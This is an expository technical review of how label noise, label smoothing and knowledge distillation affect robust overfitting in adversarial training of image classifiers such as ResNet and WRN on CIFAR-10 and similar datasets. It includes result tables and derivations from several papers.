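*Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. In ordinary training, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose quickly after epoch 60 and matched accuracy on the correctly labelled images by epoch 100. In adversarial training it rose more slowly, and a large difference remained. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a smoothing effect. A mislabelled image usually has many correctly labelled neighbours, and training on attacked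 versions of those neighbours leads the network to give the whole area their label. This makes an isolated wrong label hard to fit, and few PGD steps are needed to change the network's prediction if it does fit it. Counting those steps is therefore a good way to find mislabelled images.

They saw no obvious decline in standard test accuracy, measured on unattacked images, over 100 epochs of adversarial training, whereas ordinary training showed a clear decline. Results from longer adversarial training are less reassuring.

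### Training with 20% and 40% wrong labels

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nrat*, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels in the training set but not the test set. They used uniform noise, which changes a label to any other class with equal probability, and similar-class noise, which swaps labels within pairs such as cat and dog or truck and car. They cite a range of 8% to 38.5% for the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training and for their own method, NRAT.

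| Wrong labels | Plain, best | Plain, last | Plain, gap | NRAT, best | NRAT, last | NRAT, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.40% | 41.75% | 5.7 | 46.32% | 47.27% | −1.0 |
| 20% uniform | 46.04% | 29.18% | 16.9 | 55.38% | 48.70% | 6.7 |
| 40% uniform | 44.38% | 26.67% | 17.7 | 49.00% | 47.15% | 1.9 |
| 20% similar-class | 46.40% | 38.99% | 7.4 | 53.08% | 48.55% | 4.5 |
| 40% similar-class | 42.83% | 35.68% | 7.2 | 49.62% | 37.42% | 12.2 |

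Uniform noise barely lowers the best accuracy of plain adversarial training but triples the overfitting gap, so most of the damage occurs late in training. With this noise, standard accuracy also declines. At a 40% noise rate, it fell from 77.25% to 69.21% in plain adversarial training and from 75.80% to 60.23% in TRADES. Zhen Chen and colleagues call this "double overfitting".

Similar-class noise does much less harm, which the label-noise account of robust overfitting doesn't easily explain. An attack that makes a cat look slightly like a dog should produce label errors between similar classes, yet adding 20% similar-class noise widened the gap by less than two points. The comparison is imperfect because the team used smaller initial learning rates at some noise levels to keep training stable.

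NRAT changes the loss in TRADES so that uniform noise matters less. Call a loss L symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the network predicts. When a label flips with probability η to a random other class, the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)L(f,y)+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne y}L(f,k)=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)L(f,y)+\frac{\eta\,C}{K-1}$$

The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best classifier stays the same as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% with ten classes. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. NRAT replaces it with the sum of two losses that are:

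$$\mathrm{NCE}=\frac{\log p_y}{\sum_k\log p_k},\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

Here p is the prediction, q is the hard label, and a fixed negative number replaces log 0. NRAT also replaces the KL term in TRADES with the average of the KL divergences in both directions. For similar-class noise, the guarantee also requires a classifier with zero loss, and no known network comes close to zero loss under attack. This is consistent with the poor result at 40% similar-class noise.

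NRAT's own AutoAttack figures need caution. The method appears nine points more robust with 20% wrong labels than with none. Combined with adversarial weight perturbation, it reportedly reaches 60.68% with 40% wrong labels. That is ten points above what Daiwei Yu and colleagues measured for weight perturbation with the same architecture on the original labels. Another variant has robust accuracy above 60% but standard accuracy below 30%, which is impossible with a working attack because the unchanged image is always an allowed input. The results for plain adversarial training look more reliable, and those on the original labels are close to other measurements.

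### Flipping labels at random during training

If wrong labels make robust overfitting worse, adding more of them ought to be a bad idea. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, added them anyway and greatly reduced the overfitting. Their method chooses new labels to flip in every epoch. It starts by flipping 5%, trains on the result, and checks robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. Whenever the average over recent epochs falls, the flip rate rises by a tenth, up to a ceiling of 60%. (For TRADES, it rises by a twentieth, up to 40%.)

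NoiLIn redraws its label flips every epoch, which resolves the apparent contradiction. In a mislabelled dataset, a cat image labelled "truck" keeps that label for 200 epochs, and the network can lower its loss by memorising it. Under NoiLIn, the same image may be labelled "truck" in one epoch and "cat" in the next, so there is no lasting label to memorise.

Adversarial training uses labels twice, once when PGD computes the perturbation and once when the network learns from the result. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues tested label flips in each step separately. Flipping labels only for PGD raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. If a cat is labelled as a dog, PGD makes the image look less like a dog, which does not help to fool the network, so the result is hardly different from a clean image. Flipping labels only for learning reduced the late decline in robust accuracy, and flipping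 the same labels in both steps worked slightly better. A fixed flip rate above 30% made training unstable, especially early on. NoiLIn raises its flip rate when overfitting appears because more flips then regularize the network more strongly.

On a wide residual network, NoiLIn cut the AutoAttack gap of plain adversarial training from 5.8 points to 1.9 and raised the best accuracy from 51.06% to 52.50%. TRADES with weight perturbation hardly overfits even without NoiLIn. Adding NoiLIn mainly raised its standard accuracy, from 84.48% to 86.69% at the best checkpoint, with about the same robustness.

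### Random flips and label smoothing

On average, random flips do the same thing as a much older technique. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

$$q=(1-r)\,y_{\text{hard}}+\frac{r}{K}\mathbf{1}$$

Here r is the smoothing level and **1** is a vector of ones. If the classes are cat, dog and horse and r = 0.3, the hard label (1, 0, 0) for a cat becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

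Now leave the label hard, but flip it with probability η = 0.2 to one of the other two classes. Over ten epochs, the picture will on average be a cat eight times, a dog once and a horse once. For a given attacked image, the expected loss is

$$-(1-\eta)\log p_y-\frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne y}\log p_k$$

which is exactly the cross-entropy with the label (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). In general, a flip rate of η corresponds to r = ηK/(K − 1). Some papers state the smoothing level as η, the share taken from the correct class, and others as r, so "smoothing of 0.2" can mean slightly different labels. The match is exact only if the attack ignores the flip. In NoiLIn the attack uses the flipped label too, so the image itself also changes.

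Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues compared both techniques on a ResNet-18. The smoothing level here is the share of probability taken from the correct class, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Labels | Standard accuracy, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 84.76% | 48.09% | 43.30% | 4.8 |
| Smoothing 0.1, learning only | 85.15% | 48.60% | 43.44% | 5.2 |
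| Smoothing 0.1, learning and attack | 84.34% | 48.44% | 44.59% | 3.9 |
| Smoothing on NoiLIn's schedule | 85.20% | 48.68% | 45.23% | 3.5 |
| NoiLIn | 83.86% | 48.74% | 47.93% | 0.8 |

The fourth row is the most informative because the smoothing level there follows the same schedule as NoiLIn's flip rate. The average labels are then nearly the same, but flips reduce the gap far more, and the difference is that they are random. Suppose the network predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the cat. A smoothed label with the same values doesn't push the prediction in any direction. With random flips, the cat output gets a push up of 0.2 in most epochs and a push down of 0.8 in the others. These pushes cancel on average, but they keep the network from settling on the individual picture.

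Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They followed 30 training images over 120 epochs and found that flipping labels made each image's loss and gradient vary much more, which they compare to data augmentation. They concede that they can't explain the benefit rigorously.

### How much smoothing helps

Daiwei Yu and colleagues found a larger effect of smoothing than the NoiLIn experiments did. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, with r = 0.2:

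| Labels | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | AutoAttack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50.7% | 41.4% | 47.7% | 40.2% | 7.5 |
| Smoothed | 53.7% | 48.9% | 48.4% | 44.6% | 3.9 |

Smoothing halved the gap in Yu's experiments, but Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues concluded from the NoiLIn experiments that it had no real effect. The smoothed runs ended with similar accuracy under AutoAttack, at 44.6% for Yu and 43.96% for NoiLIn with a smoothing level of 0.2. The hard-label runs differed more, ending at 40.2% after 200 epochs for Yu and 43.30% after 120 for NoiLIn. Smoothing may have more overfitting to prevent when training goes on for longer.

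For most images, smoothed labels are probably further from the truth than hard labels, so the improvement is not good evidence that smoothing makes labels more accurate. With ten classes and r = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.82 and every other class gets 0.02. If an attacked picture is still plainly a cat, the hard label was right and smoothing adds a mismatch of 0.18. If the true distribution has moved to 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog, smoothing only reduces the mismatch from 0.25 to 0.23, because most of the probability it takes from "cat" goes to the eight classes other than "dog", such as "truck" and "ship".

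The human ratings by Bartoldson's team suggested an average mismatch of about 0.07 for hard labels, and the same calculation would give about 0.19 for smoothed labels. So if smoothing reduces overfitting, it is probably because it stops training from pushing the network towards certainty, not because it corrects the labels.

### Why smoothing looks better under PGD

At the best checkpoint, label smoothing appears to add 3.0 points under PGD-20 but only 0.7 under AutoAttack. Most of the PGD-20 gain therefore comes from PGD being less effective against the smoothed network.

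The cross-entropy gradient suggests why. If z_k is the network's raw output for class k, the direction in which PGD moves the image comes from

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y)=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,\nabla_x(z_k-z_y)$$

PGD on the cross-entropy loss pushes an image towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to the probability the network gives each class. If the network gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.45 for "dog" and 0.05 for "horse", nine tenths of the push goes towards "dog". Label smoothing trains the network to treat all wrong classes alike. If the probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, half of the push goes towards "horse", even though reaching "dog" alone would be enough. Only one of AutoAttack's four attacks relies on the cross-entropy gradient, so the others are less susceptible to this effect.

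Random flips can make an attack's results even more misleading. One version of NoiLIn flips labels only between neighbouring classes. From the best checkpoint to the last, the accuracy of a network trained this way rose from 51.35% to 56.27% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows the gradient of the difference between the correct output and the strongest wrong one. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell from 48.30% to 46.59%, so the Carlini–Wagner results alone would have given the false impression that robustness was still improving. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues found that the flips had made the differences between outputs very small, and they think this left the Carlini–Wagner attack with too little gradient to follow.

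*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested how the amount of label smoothing affects robustness. According to Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues, it found that mild smoothing, around 0.1, slightly improves robustness. Daiwei Yu and colleagues cite it for the finding that excessive smoothing reduces robustness. The NoiLIn experiments are consistent with the benefit of mild smoothing. At smoothing levels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the best AutoAttack accuracy was 47.86%, 48.60%, 48.42% and 48.26%, compared with 48.09% for hard labels. The largest gain was only half a percentage point.

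### More smoothing for harder examples

Uniform smoothing applies the same amount of smoothing to the labels of a clear photograph of a cat and a barely recognisable one. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues, who traced much of the overfitting to hard examples, proposed difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which sets each example's smoothing level according to its difficulty.

For the first 90 epochs, training runs with hard labels while the program records how often the network misclassifies the clean version of each image. It then rescales these error rates so that the easiest image has difficulty s = 0 and the hardest s = 1. From then on, the labelled class of image i gets the probability

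$$\lambda_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

and each of the other K − 1 classes gets (1 − λ_i)/(K − 1). The constant λ is the probability left to the labelled class of the hardest image. Take three classes and λ = 0.6. The easiest image keeps the label (1, 0, 0), one of middling difficulty gets (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the hardest gets (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

An experiment compared DPLS with uniform smoothing of the same average strength to test whether the targeting matters. These results are for plain adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 at 8/255. A³ is the stronger attack.

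| Dataset | PGD: hard | PGD: uniform | PGD: DPLS | A³: hard | A³: uniform | A³: DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.44% | 57.20% | 58.43% | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.82% | 32.26% | 35.10% | 27.36% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 52.88% | 66.20% | 76.53% | 35.20% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 36.49% | 35.66% | 38.27% | 33.12% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

Under A³, uniform smoothing added almost nothing to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and lowered it on STL-10, while DPLS added about two points on all three datasets. Standard accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline. On CIFAR-10, DPLS also gained about two points at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 1.5 points at 2/255. Combining it with TRADES at 8/255 gained 1.1 points over TRADES alone. Both methods used the same amount of smoothing, so the benefit comes from where DPLS applies it.

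PGD overstates the gain most in the SVHN row, where DPLS appears to gain nearly 24 points under PGD but fewer than seven under A³, the stronger attack. The gain under A³ is still the largest of the four.

With DPLS, the network fitted the hard training images less closely and learned the easier ones faster, and its robust test accuracy rose. We would expect this if the method works by preventing memorisation.

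### Different smoothing for each class

Smoothing can also vary by class, but here the useful direction is the opposite, with less smoothing for hard classes. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve accuracy on the classes where robust networks do worst. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing level of 0.2 for every class, then used 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. The average over all classes rose only from 52.12% to 52.36%, so the other eight classes must have lost an average of about 1.5 points.

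A sharper label is a stronger demand. When a picture could belong to a hard class or an easy one, sharper labels for the hard class pull the decision boundary in its favour. Zhao and colleagues prove for two classes that this narrows the difference in error, provided the hard class remains the harder one. Their full method, anti-bias soft label distillation, starts from the soft labels of a robust teacher network and gives each class c its own temperature:

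$$q_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T_c)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T_c)}$$

Here z is the teacher's raw output. If the network being trained makes more errors on one class than on others, the method lowers that class's temperature, which sharpens its labels. The aim is to equalize the error across classes.

This is compatible with DPLS, which smooths hard examples more. A hard class contains many images that a network can learn robustly, and sharper labels help it learn them. DPLS targets individual images that the network would otherwise memorise. The two methods also have different goals, since DPLS is meant to raise average robustness and Zhao and colleagues try to even it out across classes.

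In this first test, Zhao and colleagues measured the class accuracies with PGD, which tends to overstate the robustness of models trained with smoothed labels. The hard classes had sharper labels, so their gains are probably real, but the easy classes may have lost more accuracy than PGD measured.

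## Soft labels from a separately trained teacher

Uniform label smoothing gives every picture of a cat the same soft label, whether the attack has made it look slightly like a dog or a frog. A trained network can supply a different label for each picture. Knowledge distillation does this by training a student network on the predictions of a teacher network. People normally use distillation to compress a large network into a small one, but it can also reduce robust overfitting.

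### Distillation as a change of labels

Most versions keep part of the hard label. If p_t is the teacher's prediction and λ the mixing weight, the student trains on the label

$$\tilde q=(1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{hard}}+\lambda\,p_t$$

Many papers instead write distillation as two losses, one for the hard label and one for the teacher's prediction. Daiwei Yu and colleagues point out that this amounts to changing the label. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the weighted sum of the two losses equals a single loss on the mixed label.

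A student trained by a non-robust teacher is not robust either. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) therefore used a robust teacher. The students gained some robustness even when trained only on clean images, and more when trained on attacked images. The aim was to save time, since one robust teacher could be used to train many small students.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied distillation to robust overfitting in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. Their teachers have the same architecture as the student, so this is self-distillation and doesn't compress the model. The student learns from the hard labels and two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained without attacks. The method also averages the student's weights over training. Across five datasets, standard accuracy rose by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to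 2.03. The researchers also tested the networks with adversarial examples made on other networks to check for gradient masking.

These gains come from several changes at once, so they don't show what the robust teacher's labels contribute. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, note that some methods take their labels from a non-robust teacher, a network trained on clean images, while others avoid such labels as harmful. They argue that clean training captures useful features that adversarial training misses, but that a student needs help to learn them under attack.

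### Relabelling attacked images

Chengyu Dong and colleagues used only the robust teacher and chose the temperature and mixing weight automatically. Their method, KD-AT-Auto, begins with an ordinary adversarial training run, which produces the teacher. A second network of the same architecture then trains from scratch. PGD attacks this second network, and the teacher classifies each attacked image x′. If z is the teacher's raw output, the new label is

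$$\tilde q=\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x')/T\big)+(1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{hard}}$$

The softmax turns raw outputs into probabilities. Because the teacher sees the attacked image, its part of the label can change with the perturbation.

On CIFAR-10 the method chose T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and truck, and the teacher's raw outputs for an attacked cat are 3, 2 and 0. Without a temperature, its prediction would be (0.71, 0.26, 0.04). Dividing the outputs by 1.47 gives 2.04, 1.36 and 0, and the prediction flattens to (0.61, 0.31, 0.08). Mixing in one fifth of the hard label gives

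$$0.8\times(0.61,\,0.31,\,0.08)+0.2\times(1,\,0,\,0)\approx(0.69,\,0.25,\,0.06)$$

If people would call the attacked picture a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, the teacher's soft label is much closer to those proportions than the hard label is. The benefit is smaller if the teacher misclassifies the picture, with outputs of 2, 3 and 0. The table gives the label mismatch in both cases.

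| Label for the attacked cat | Teacher favours "cat" | Teacher favours "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Teacher's prediction at T = 1.47 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Mixed label, λ = 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

In the second case the mixed label is (0.45, 0.49, 0.06), which slightly favours "dog". At λ = 0.8, a wrong class overtakes the labelled class whenever the teacher's probability for it is higher by more than 0.25. At λ = 0.5, no other class can overtake the labelled class, because the labelled class always gets at least half the probability.

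### What the two theorems prove

Chengyu Dong and colleagues support each of the two adjustments with a theorem. They prove in Theorem 5.1 that, for attacked images the teacher classifies correctly, some temperature makes the teacher's prediction at least as close to the true label distribution as it was before scaling. This is trivially true because T = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged.

The proof shows something more useful. It picks the temperature at which the most likely class gets exactly its true probability, P\*. Both distributions then have 1 − P\* left for the other classes. Even if they place it on entirely different classes, the distance between them is at most 1 − P\*. The hard label's distance from the truth is 1 minus the true probability of the labelled class, which can't be smaller than 1 − P\*. So

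$$\|f(x';T^*)-P(Y'|x')\|_{TV}\;\le\;1-P^*\;\le\;\|y_{\text{hard}}-P(Y'|x')\|_{TV}$$

With the right temperature, then, the teacher's prediction is at least as accurate as the hard label. But the argument doesn't depend on how the teacher divides probability among the other classes. If the labelled class is still the most likely, a uniformly smoothed label that gives it probability P\* satisfies the same bound. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer a teacher to label smoothing, although a teacher that recognises the resemblance to a dog should do better in practice.

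Theorem 5.2 covers images that the teacher misclassifies, provided the most likely class has a true probability of at least one half. It states that some mixing weight λ makes the label no worse than the teacher's prediction alone, which is again trivial, since λ = 1 gives that prediction. The proof also supports a stronger result here. It assumes that the hard label names the most likely class, and chooses λ so that this class gets its true probability. The inequalities then imply that the mixed label is strictly closer to the truth than the teacher's prediction. In the example where the teacher favours "dog", this choice gives λ = 0.43 and reduces the mismatch from 0.39 to 0.03.

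Both proofs choose their setting separately for each image and need to know its true label distribution. A practical method has neither luxury.

### Choosing the temperature and mixing weight

KD-AT-Auto uses one temperature and one mixing weight for the whole training set. To check whether this is reasonable, Chengyu Dong's team used their blended CIFAR-10 images, treating the blend proportions as the true probabilities. The best temperature for correctly classified images was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best mixing weight for misclassified ones was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. The team concluded that a single pair of values would suit nearly all images. But the temperature range is wide enough that, with raw outputs of 3, 2 and 0, the probability of "cat" varies from 0.88 to 0.61, so some images need sharper labels and others flatter ones.

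To choose the pair, they attack a set of held-out images and minimise the cross-entropy of the mixed prediction. They can't mix in each image's own hard label, because λ = 0 would then always win with a loss of zero. A network that has overfitted in ordinary adversarial training takes the hard label's place:

$$T,\lambda=\arg\min\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\big(\lambda f_\theta(x';T)+(1-\lambda)f_{\theta_s}(x';T)\big)_y\big]$$

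Here f_θ is the teacher and f_θs the overfitted network. The search adds almost no computation, since both networks already exist.

The justification is that cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction matches the true label distribution, which holds if the labels y come from that distribution. But the method makes its validation set by attacking clean images and copying their labels, as in training. The search therefore finds the label that best predicts an attacked image's original class, not what a person would now see in the image. Robust test accuracy also uses copied labels, so the search may improve it without correcting the mismatch that motivated the search.

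A second difficulty is that the teacher has trained on the images it will label. It is probably more confident about them than about held-out images, so a temperature that suits held-out images may be too low for the training set.

### Measured results

Chengyu Dong and colleagues compared hard labels, teacher labels with the settings Tianlong Chen's team suggested (T = 2, λ = 0.5), and teacher labels with settings chosen automatically. They trained a ResNet-18 with a perturbation bound of 8/255, for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 80 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

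| Dataset | Labels | T, λ | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Gap | Standard accuracy, best robust checkpoint | Standard accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | – | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 | 82.67% | 84.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed settings | 2, 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 | 82.89% | 85.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Automatic | 1.47, 0.80 | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 | 84.26% | 84.47% |
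| CIFAR-100 | Hard | – | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 | 57.33% | 57.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed settings | 2, 0.5 | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 | 57.24% | 60.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Automatic | 1.53, 0.83 | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 | 58.80% | 59.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Hard | – | 17.20% | 15.40% | 1.80 | 47.72% | 47.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Fixed settings | 2, 0.5 | 17.86% | 17.18% | 0.68 | 47.73% | 48.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Automatic | 1.23, 0.85 | 18.29% | 18.39% | −0.10 | 47.46% | 47.56% |

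Automatic settings almost eliminated the gap on all three datasets. Early stopping is the fairest comparison because it also avoids the decline. On CIFAR-10, the final network trained on automatic labels had 1.5 points higher robust accuracy and 1.8 points higher standard accuracy than the early-stopped network trained on hard labels. Robust accuracy also held up when training continued to 400 epochs.

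Other networks gave similar results on CIFAR-10. For a WRN-34-10, the gap shrank from 6.25 points to 0.46 and the best robust accuracy rose from 52.29% to 54.17%. For a WRN-28-5, the gap fell from 6.96 to 0.37. With TRADES, the method also reduced the gap from 2.97 to 0.36, but it raised the best accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

On SVHN, the team tested the labels only in combination with a second, non-robust teacher and weight averaging. Robust accuracy fell from 47.83% to 39.77% with plain adversarial training, from 47.88% to 46.46% with the combination under fixed settings, and from 50.58% to 50.09% under automatic settings. On CIFAR-10, the combination with fixed settings cut the drop to 0.09 points, which left almost no room for automatic settings to reduce it further.

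Unlike uniform label smoothing, these teacher labels do not look better under PGD than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 they raised the best accuracy by 1.4 points under PGD with 1,000 steps, 1.7 under AutoAttack, and 1.8 under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

It is less clear why the automatic settings work so much better than the fixed ones. They cut the hard label's share from 50% to 20%, so the improvement may simply mean that hard labels do harm. Across a range of values for each setting, the best ones agreed with those from the validation loss, so the search does find good settings. But the improvement doesn't establish that the labels are closer to the true distribution.

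Chengyu Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher needs a full training run of its own, and that the calibration improves the labels only on average over the training set, not for each image. Finding the true label distribution of individual attacked images remains an open problem. Distillation also slows the second run. Daiwei Yu's team counted three or four forward passes per training step for the distillation methods they compared, and two for a method without a teacher.

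### Strong teachers whose students overfit

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Hongsin Lee and Chung tested whether more robust teachers give better labels. They used 15 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard as teachers and trained a ResNet-18 student from each on CIFAR-10 with six distillation methods. Averaged over the methods, the students of five teachers were less robust than a network trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack.

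The most robust of the 15 teachers, the WRN-94-16 built by Bartoldson's team, was one of the five, and its students averaged 43.17%. The best students averaged 51.87%, and their teacher was the second least robust. Chen and Lee (2021) had trained that teacher on soft labels in *LTD* because they consider hard labels too imprecise for ambiguous images.

An older explanation, robust saturation, is that a small student can't learn well from a teacher that is too large. Teacher size can't be the whole reason, because four of the teachers shared the WRN-28-10 architecture and their students' averages ranged from 41.8% to 48.5%.

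Hongsin Lee and Chung found a better explanation in the teachers' confidence, which they measured by entropy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when a prediction gives one class a probability of 1, and about 2.30 when it gives ten classes equal probability. On adversarial images made to fool the student, the teachers whose students did badly made predictions with much lower entropy. The table shows two of these teachers and two whose students did well, all used with the same distillation method. The overfitting gap is measured under 20-step PGD.

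| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's overfitting gap | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 98% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 68% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 20% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 15% |

These teachers differ in many ways besides confidence. In a more controlled experiment, Hongsin Lee and Chung kept the WRN-70-16 as the teacher and mixed increasing shares of the hard label into its predictions. The student's variance rose steadily with the hard label's share, and higher variance was associated with more overfitting. Since only the labels changed, overconfident labels are very likely a cause of the overfitting. KD-AT-Auto also did better at λ = 0.8 than at λ = 0.5, which fits this explanation.

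The results fit poorly with the view that soft labels help because they are more accurate. In the method behind the table, the student learns the teacher's prediction for the clean image, so its labels don't change when the attack changes the image. The overfitting gap nevertheless fell to 0.15 points with the WRN-34-10. The most robust teacher should also come closest to human judgement of attacked images, yet its students were among the worst. Even the two of the six methods that use the teacher's predictions on attacked images reached less than 45% with that teacher.

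### Giving confident labels less weight

The last column of the table shows how often an attack on the student also affects the teacher. Let δ_S be the perturbation that attacks the student and δ_T the one that attacks the teacher. Hongsin Lee and Chung call an image transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x)\big)\ge\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

An image is transferable if the student's perturbation brings the teacher's prediction at least as close to the teacher's prediction under an attack on itself as to its prediction for the clean image. With the WRN-94-16 as the teacher, a student trained on only the 4,839 transferable images reached 44.00% robust accuracy, compared with 43.05% for the other 45,161 images and 44.42% for all 50,000. Using the full set instead of the transferable images therefore added only 0.42 points of robust accuracy,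 but it raised standard accuracy by 3.6 points.

Their method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), keeps all the images but weights each one's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction:

$$L=\frac1N\sum_i H\big(f_T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)\,L_i$$

If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, the image's weight is about 0.08. If it gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the weight is about 0.67. Distillation already uses these predictions, so the weights require no extra passes through the teacher.

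To motivate using entropy, H, the paper proves that an image's transferability is at least H + log m, where m is the smallest probability in the teacher's prediction under its own attack. Hongsin Lee and Chung concede that this bound can be useless for overconfident teachers. With K classes, H is at most log K and m is at most 1/K, so the bound is never positive, and it reaches zero only when both predictions are completely flat. It therefore can't guarantee that an image is transferable except in that extreme case, and the support for entropy weights comes from the experiments.

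The results for SAAD are fairly convincing. With a WRN-94-16 teacher, it raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy to 50.34%, from 44.94% with the distillation method it builds on. With a WRN-28-10 teacher, accuracy rose from 44.76% to 50.35%. SAAD's weights also cut the overfitting gap with the WRN-94-16 from 5.44 points to 0.93. With a teacher that already worked well, the weights made almost no difference (52.69% compared with 52.55%). That teacher still produced a more robust student without the weights than either of the other two did with them.

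### Confident and uncertain teachers in theory

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Hongsin Lee and Chung attribute the harm to the teacher's confidence on the unlearnable images. Their theorem concerns a two-layer network that can't detect the useful feature in a few of its training images, and they extend it to students with a teacher.

Both teachers in the theorem are robust, and both are confident and correct about the images whose feature the student can detect. On the few other images, the confident teacher can detect the feature, so it gives the correct class a probability close to 1. The uncertain teacher can't, so it gives each of the two classes a probability of one half.

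The student's prediction starts near one half on these images too. The uncertain teacher's label is also near one half, so the gradient is close to zero and the student has nothing to memorise. The confident teacher's label keeps the gradient large, which moves the student's prediction towards certainty. Since the student can't detect the feature that justifies the label, it can fit the label only by memorising the noise in individual images. By the theorem, the uncertain teacher's student ends with a robust test error near zero, while the confident teacher's student has an error of about one half or more. The near-zero guarantee covers only a limited training time, but this is long enough for the confident teacher's student to memorise noise.

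In this model, the correct label of every image is certain. The confident teacher's labels are almost exactly right, while the uncertain teacher's labels on the unlearnable images have a mismatch of one half. The less accurate labels still produce the better student, so the benefit of soft labels in this theorem does not come from correcting label noise. Like the theorem for hard labels, this one limits the training attack to the useful feature, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in real training.

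The CIFAR-10 experiments with a growing share of unlearnable images are consistent with this. As the share rose, the student of a confident teacher overfitted more, much as in plain adversarial training, while the student of an uncertain teacher stayed stable even at 20%. The latter's robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, which suggests that it did not fit some of the unlearnable images. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) had reported that distillation changes training mainly on images that are difficult for a network or that it memorises.

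### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

This suggests a way to pick a teacher before distilling from it. Identifying the unlearnable set takes many networks, so Hongsin Lee and Chung approximate it with one. They adversarially train a reference network, take its peak checkpoint, and collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack. They then attack each candidate teacher on those images with ten PGD steps and compute the average entropy of its predictions. Across many public models, higher entropy correlated with greater student robustness, while the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy correlated negatively with it.

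They compared two teachers in detail, a low-entropy WRN-70-16 and a high-entropy WRN-34-20 from Chen and Lee, using the same five distillation methods with each. The figures are averages over the five methods.

| Measure | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's standard accuracy, last | 84.33% | 85.10% |
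| Student's AutoAttack accuracy, last | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Fall in robust test accuracy from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |
| Robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |

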